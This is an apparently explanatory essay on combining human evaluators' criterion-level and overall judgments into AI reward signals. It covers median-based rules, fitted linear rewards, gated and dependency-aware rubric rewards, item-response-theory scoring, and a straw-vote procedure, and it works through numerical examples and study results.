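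- *Efficiency*: if one paper's recommendations, sorted from highest to lowest, are all at least as high as another's, the rule rates it at least as high.
- *Strategyproofness*: no reviewer can bring the results closer to their own opinion by misreporting it.

Only p = q = 1 satisfies all three. The method then adds up the absolute differences, and the best rule gives each paper the median of its recommendations (the lower of the two middle ones if the number is even). Squaring the differences, with p = q = 2, would give the average, which a reviewer can lower by reporting a 1 instead of a 6.

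Efficiency can also fail when p is 2 and q is 1. Suppose three reviewers give one paper recommendations of 10, 1 and 1, and give another 1, 2 and 1, in the same order. When sorted, the first paper's recommendations are at least as good as the second's. But if neither paper is better on every criterion, the method gives the first about 1.29 and the second about 1.44.

Noothigattu and colleagues applied the method to 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers from a 2017 conference. The learned rule differed from a reviewer's actual recommendation by an average of 0.47 points on a ten-point scale. When they selected as many papers as the conference had accepted, 79.2% of the selections were the same, so about 135 of the 649 accepted papers would have been rejected. They consider the new list better because it reflects the whole community's priorities, but they had no independent measure of the papers' quality.

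Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022), in *No Agreement Without Loss*, point out that under the three conditions, if the reviewers agree on the parts, the result is just the median direct verdict, and the part scores play no role. The median can also stay the same when one recommendation rises sharply, as when 8, 8, 3 and 8 becomes 8, 8, 9 and 8. Barceló and colleagues prove that a method cannot be strategyproof if it always responds to such increases, satisfies consensus and changes smoothly with the data. When reviewers disagree about the parts, the original guarantees fail even for p = q = 1, and a reviewer can gain a lot from a tiny misreport.

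A developer who learns the rule must also decide whether to apply it before or after pooling the evaluators' verdicts. In the original advice example, all three evaluators' verdicts fit the rule "acceptable if and only if accurate and respectful". Noothigattu and colleagues would apply the learned rule to each evaluator's verdicts on the parts and take the median of the results, which rejects the advice. A developer who applied the same rule to the majority verdict on each part would accept it.

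### Linear rewards that overrule everyone

A weighted sum is a much narrower rule, and it can fail to rank first even an answer that everyone prefers. Suppose three answers differ only in warmth, and everyone prefers the moderately warm one. A positive weight on warmth puts the warmest answer first, and a negative weight puts the coldest first. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) show the same limit with three points on a line in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*.

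The problem remains even when a weighted sum could respect everyone's preferences. Ge, Halpern and colleagues showed in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that the standard way of fitting a reward model to comparisons, and broad generalisations of it, can rank an answer below one that everybody likes less. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that this can happen even if every evaluator's own preferences follow a weighted sum.

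For example, five evaluators compare every pair of four answers. Four of the evaluators give a point of accuracy five times the weight of a point of respect, and the fifth does the reverse.

| Answer | Accuracy | Respect | Preferred by the four | Preferred by the fifth | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | fourth | first | −1.5 |
| B | 2 | 5 | third | third | −0.7 |
| C | 2 | 6 | second | second | −0.9 |
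| D | 9 | 1 | first | fourth | 0.4 |

Answer C is as accurate as B and more respectful, so all five evaluators prefer it. But fitting a weighted sum to the 30 comparisons by the standard method gives accuracy a weight of 0.07 and respect a weight of −0.17, so B gets the higher reward. The comparisons record only which answer won, not by how much. Most evaluators rank A last, B and C in the middle, and D first. From A to D, accuracy rises and respect falls. B and C are roughly halfway between A and D on respect but almost level with A on accuracy, so falling respect fits the comparisons better than rising accuracy does. The fitted reward therefore penalises respect, which every evaluator values.

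Forbidding negative weights, as Noothigattu and colleagues' condition on f would, helps only partly, because the weight on respect becomes zero and B and C tie. Ge and colleagues propose a rule based on Copeland's voting method. It respects unanimous preferences and consistent majorities if every evaluator's ranking follows some weighted sum. Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption and let each answer's reward differ slightly from the weighted sum. Only the weighted sum can score new answers, so they also penalise its mistakes. On one set of real comparisons, their weighted sum violated the two requirements 16% less often than one fitted in the standard way.

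### Gates and dependencies between criteria

A developer may instead keep the weighted sum but limit what it can trade off. In the rubric for the woman's question, a plain sum could not tell advice that met only the two essential criteria from advice that ignored her wishes but met everything else. A gate separates them. In Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, the reward is

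reward = m × (w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ),

where sⱼ is the score on criterion j and wⱼ its weight. The gate m is 0 if the answer fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two or more of them, and otherwise 1. (Repetitive answers and answers that mix languages also get 0.) Advice that ignores the woman's wishes now scores nothing, however many extras it includes.

Yu and colleagues used this reward to train a model on questions about images. The model's average score over 15 benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than after training that only checked final answers. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the gate, because the method also used programs to check as many criteria as possible and hid the correct answers from the model that extracted the values to check.

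Gates are sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a judge marks each essential criterion correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a faultless answer passes all the criteria 77% of the time when there are five and 60% of the time when there are ten. With gates, a model also learns nothing from a request if every answer it writes fails an essential criterion, because all the answers score zero and training cannot favour the one that came closest.

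Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, soften the gate and apply it only where one criterion depends on another. An answer should earn less credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong, for example, and a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. A model draws a graph of these dependencies for each rubric before training. The judge gives each criterion a probability pᵢ that the answer meets it, and the method adjusts it to

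qᵢ = pᵢ × Πⱼ [ qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼᵢ ],

where the product covers the criteria j on which criterion i depends. The number λⱼᵢ is the share of credit that survives if criterion j fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if criterion i applies only when j holds. Suppose that suggesting changes to the house deserves full credit only if the medical facts are right, and that this is a strong prerequisite. If the judge is 90% sure that the advice suggests such changes and 50% sure that it is accurate, the credit is 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.54.

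Lv and colleagues trained two models with three versions of the reward and averaged the results over a medical, a legal and a writing benchmark.

| | Plain weighted sum | Hard gates | Graph with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than the plain sum, which fits the worry about judges' mistakes, although all-or-nothing groups of criteria had improved medical answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Which criteria a gate covers, and how reliably the judge marks them, may matter more than whether a rubric has gates. The graph also requires someone to decide which criteria depend on which, and how strongly. If two criteria are independent, as accuracy and respect might be, the graph trades them off as a plain sum would.

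### Criteria that make up quality and criteria that indicate it

Whether to use a gate, a weight or a fitted formula depends on whether a criterion is part of what makes a response acceptable or only a sign that it is. Accuracy and respect are part of what makes the advice to the woman acceptable. Mentioning a support group may only be a sign that the system took her situation seriously, and advice without it could be just as good.

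Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat every criterion as a sign. They adapt a method for scoring exams, in which each answer to a question is evidence of the student's ability. In *Rubric Response Theory*, an answer has a single hidden quality z, and the probability that it meets criterion j is

P(criterion j met) = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ)).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty bⱼ is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination aⱼ measures how sharply the criterion separates better answers from worse ones. A small network estimates both numbers from the request and the criterion's wording. The reward is the value of z that best fits the whole pattern of marks, given a prior assumption about how quality varies. Two answers that meet the same number of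 criteria can therefore get different rewards.

Averaged over four datasets, Qwen3.5-4B's answers met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria after training with this reward than after training with the usual weighted sum. With two other models, the two rewards did about equally well. Yazdani and colleagues trained each version only once. The clearer benefit was that the judge can mark fewer criteria, because the method can choose the most informative ones. With only half the criteria marked, Qwen3.5-4B did about as well as it had with the weighted sum and every criterion marked.

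The model assumes that all the criteria rise with one shared quality and that, once we know this quality, one mark gives no further information about another. This is reasonable for ten questions about the same medical facts, but it is a poor assumption for values that compete. Suppose a rubric has five criteria about accuracy, which tend to hold or fail together, and one about respect, which varies independently of them. Respect is then a weak indicator of the shared quality, so the method gives it low discrimination and it hardly affects the reward. Yet respect needed its own criterion because it varies independently of accuracy. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that rubrics with explicit trade-offs may need several quality targets, which would bring back the question of how to weigh them.

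The same distinction limits what a developer can learn from the hiring studies. A test score is only evidence of how well someone will do the job, so employers can use later performance to find the best weights, but no later event shows how much respect is worth compared with accuracy. A gate makes sense for a criterion that is part of being acceptable, but rejecting advice that lacks something that is only a sign of quality would discard good answers.

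### Treating a conflict as a reason to look again

The methods above all produce a verdict automatically. List and Pettit also proposed a procedure for groups that can talk to each other, which they call the *straw-vote procedure*. It has three steps:

1. The group takes a provisional vote on each question as it comes up.
2. After each vote, it checks whether the result is consistent with its earlier ones.
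3. If it is not, the members discuss which of the clashing answers to give up, the new one or an earlier one, and settle that by a vote.

In the original advice example, the group provisionally finds the advice accurate and then respectful, each time by two to one. In the third vote, the group rejects the advice by two to one, so it stops. It can then change its answer on accuracy, on respect or on the advice as a whole, or decide that its connection rule was wrong.

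If the rule stands, one person changing one part verdict is always enough to end the conflict, as long as that person's direct verdict follows from their part verdicts. The result is acceptance if evaluator 2 decides that the last paragraph is respectful, or if evaluator 3 decides that the medical facts are right. The other four possible changes lead to rejection. So the same provisional votes can end in either verdict, depending on who is persuaded to change which part verdict.

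It therefore matters who decides. A vote is a poor way to settle whether the system understated how fast the woman will lose her sight, since an eye specialist can check. Here that check would end the dispute. If the system did understate it, evaluators 1 and 2 have to change their verdict on accuracy, and all three reject the advice. If it did not, evaluator 3 has no objection left, and the advice passes by two to one.

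The woman is a better authority than any evaluator on whether the last paragraph dismisses her wishes, if the developer can ask her. The evaluators should also be free to revise the connection rule, unless they are applying the developer's written policy. A chair who alone decides which answer the group reconsiders has much the same power as someone who picks the sub-questions.

During discussion, a confident evaluator may persuade the others of a mistake. Their errors are then no longer independent, which removes much of the benefit of having a panel. The developer should therefore store the first answers alongside the revised ones. If the evaluators still disagree after discussion, the developer could apply a distance-based rule, but in this example it produces a three-way tie.

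The time this procedure takes depends heavily on the length of the rubric. Suppose three evaluators judge 1,000 outputs, and each accepts each criterion with probability 0.9, independently. With two criteria, they give 9,000 answers, including the direct verdicts, and have about 40 conflicts to discuss. With twenty criteria, they give 63,000 answers and have about 530 conflicts. If all three spend ten minutes discussing each conflict, the discussions take a total of 20 hours of evaluator time with two criteria and 265 hours with twenty. Evaluators must also be able to judge the whole output, so when outputs are too large for that, a developer can use the procedure only on smaller test cases.

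A check that takes less work looks for conflicts within one person's answers. According to Barceló and colleagues, the organisers of the AAAI 2022 conference used Noothigattu and colleagues' method to find reviews whose overall recommendation seemed to weigh the criteria very differently from the community's. This can reveal a reviewer who has unusual priorities or who filled in the form carelessly. It would not have flagged anyone in the original advice example, where each evaluator follows the shared rule and only the majority answers break it. A developer therefore needs to check both each evaluator's answers and the majority answers for conflicts.

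Conflicts can also help a developer choose a procedure for later cases. *A meta-analytic perspective on the valid use of subjective human judgement* notes that medical school applicants whom a formula would admit and a reviewer would reject, or the reverse, make it possible to compare the two methods. For AI outputs, a developer could record what each factual check found. If the checks usually support the evaluators who sensed that something was wrong, the direct verdict deserves more weight on questions of that kind. If the checks usually find no error in the part an evaluator objected to, the majority verdicts on the parts deserve more weight.
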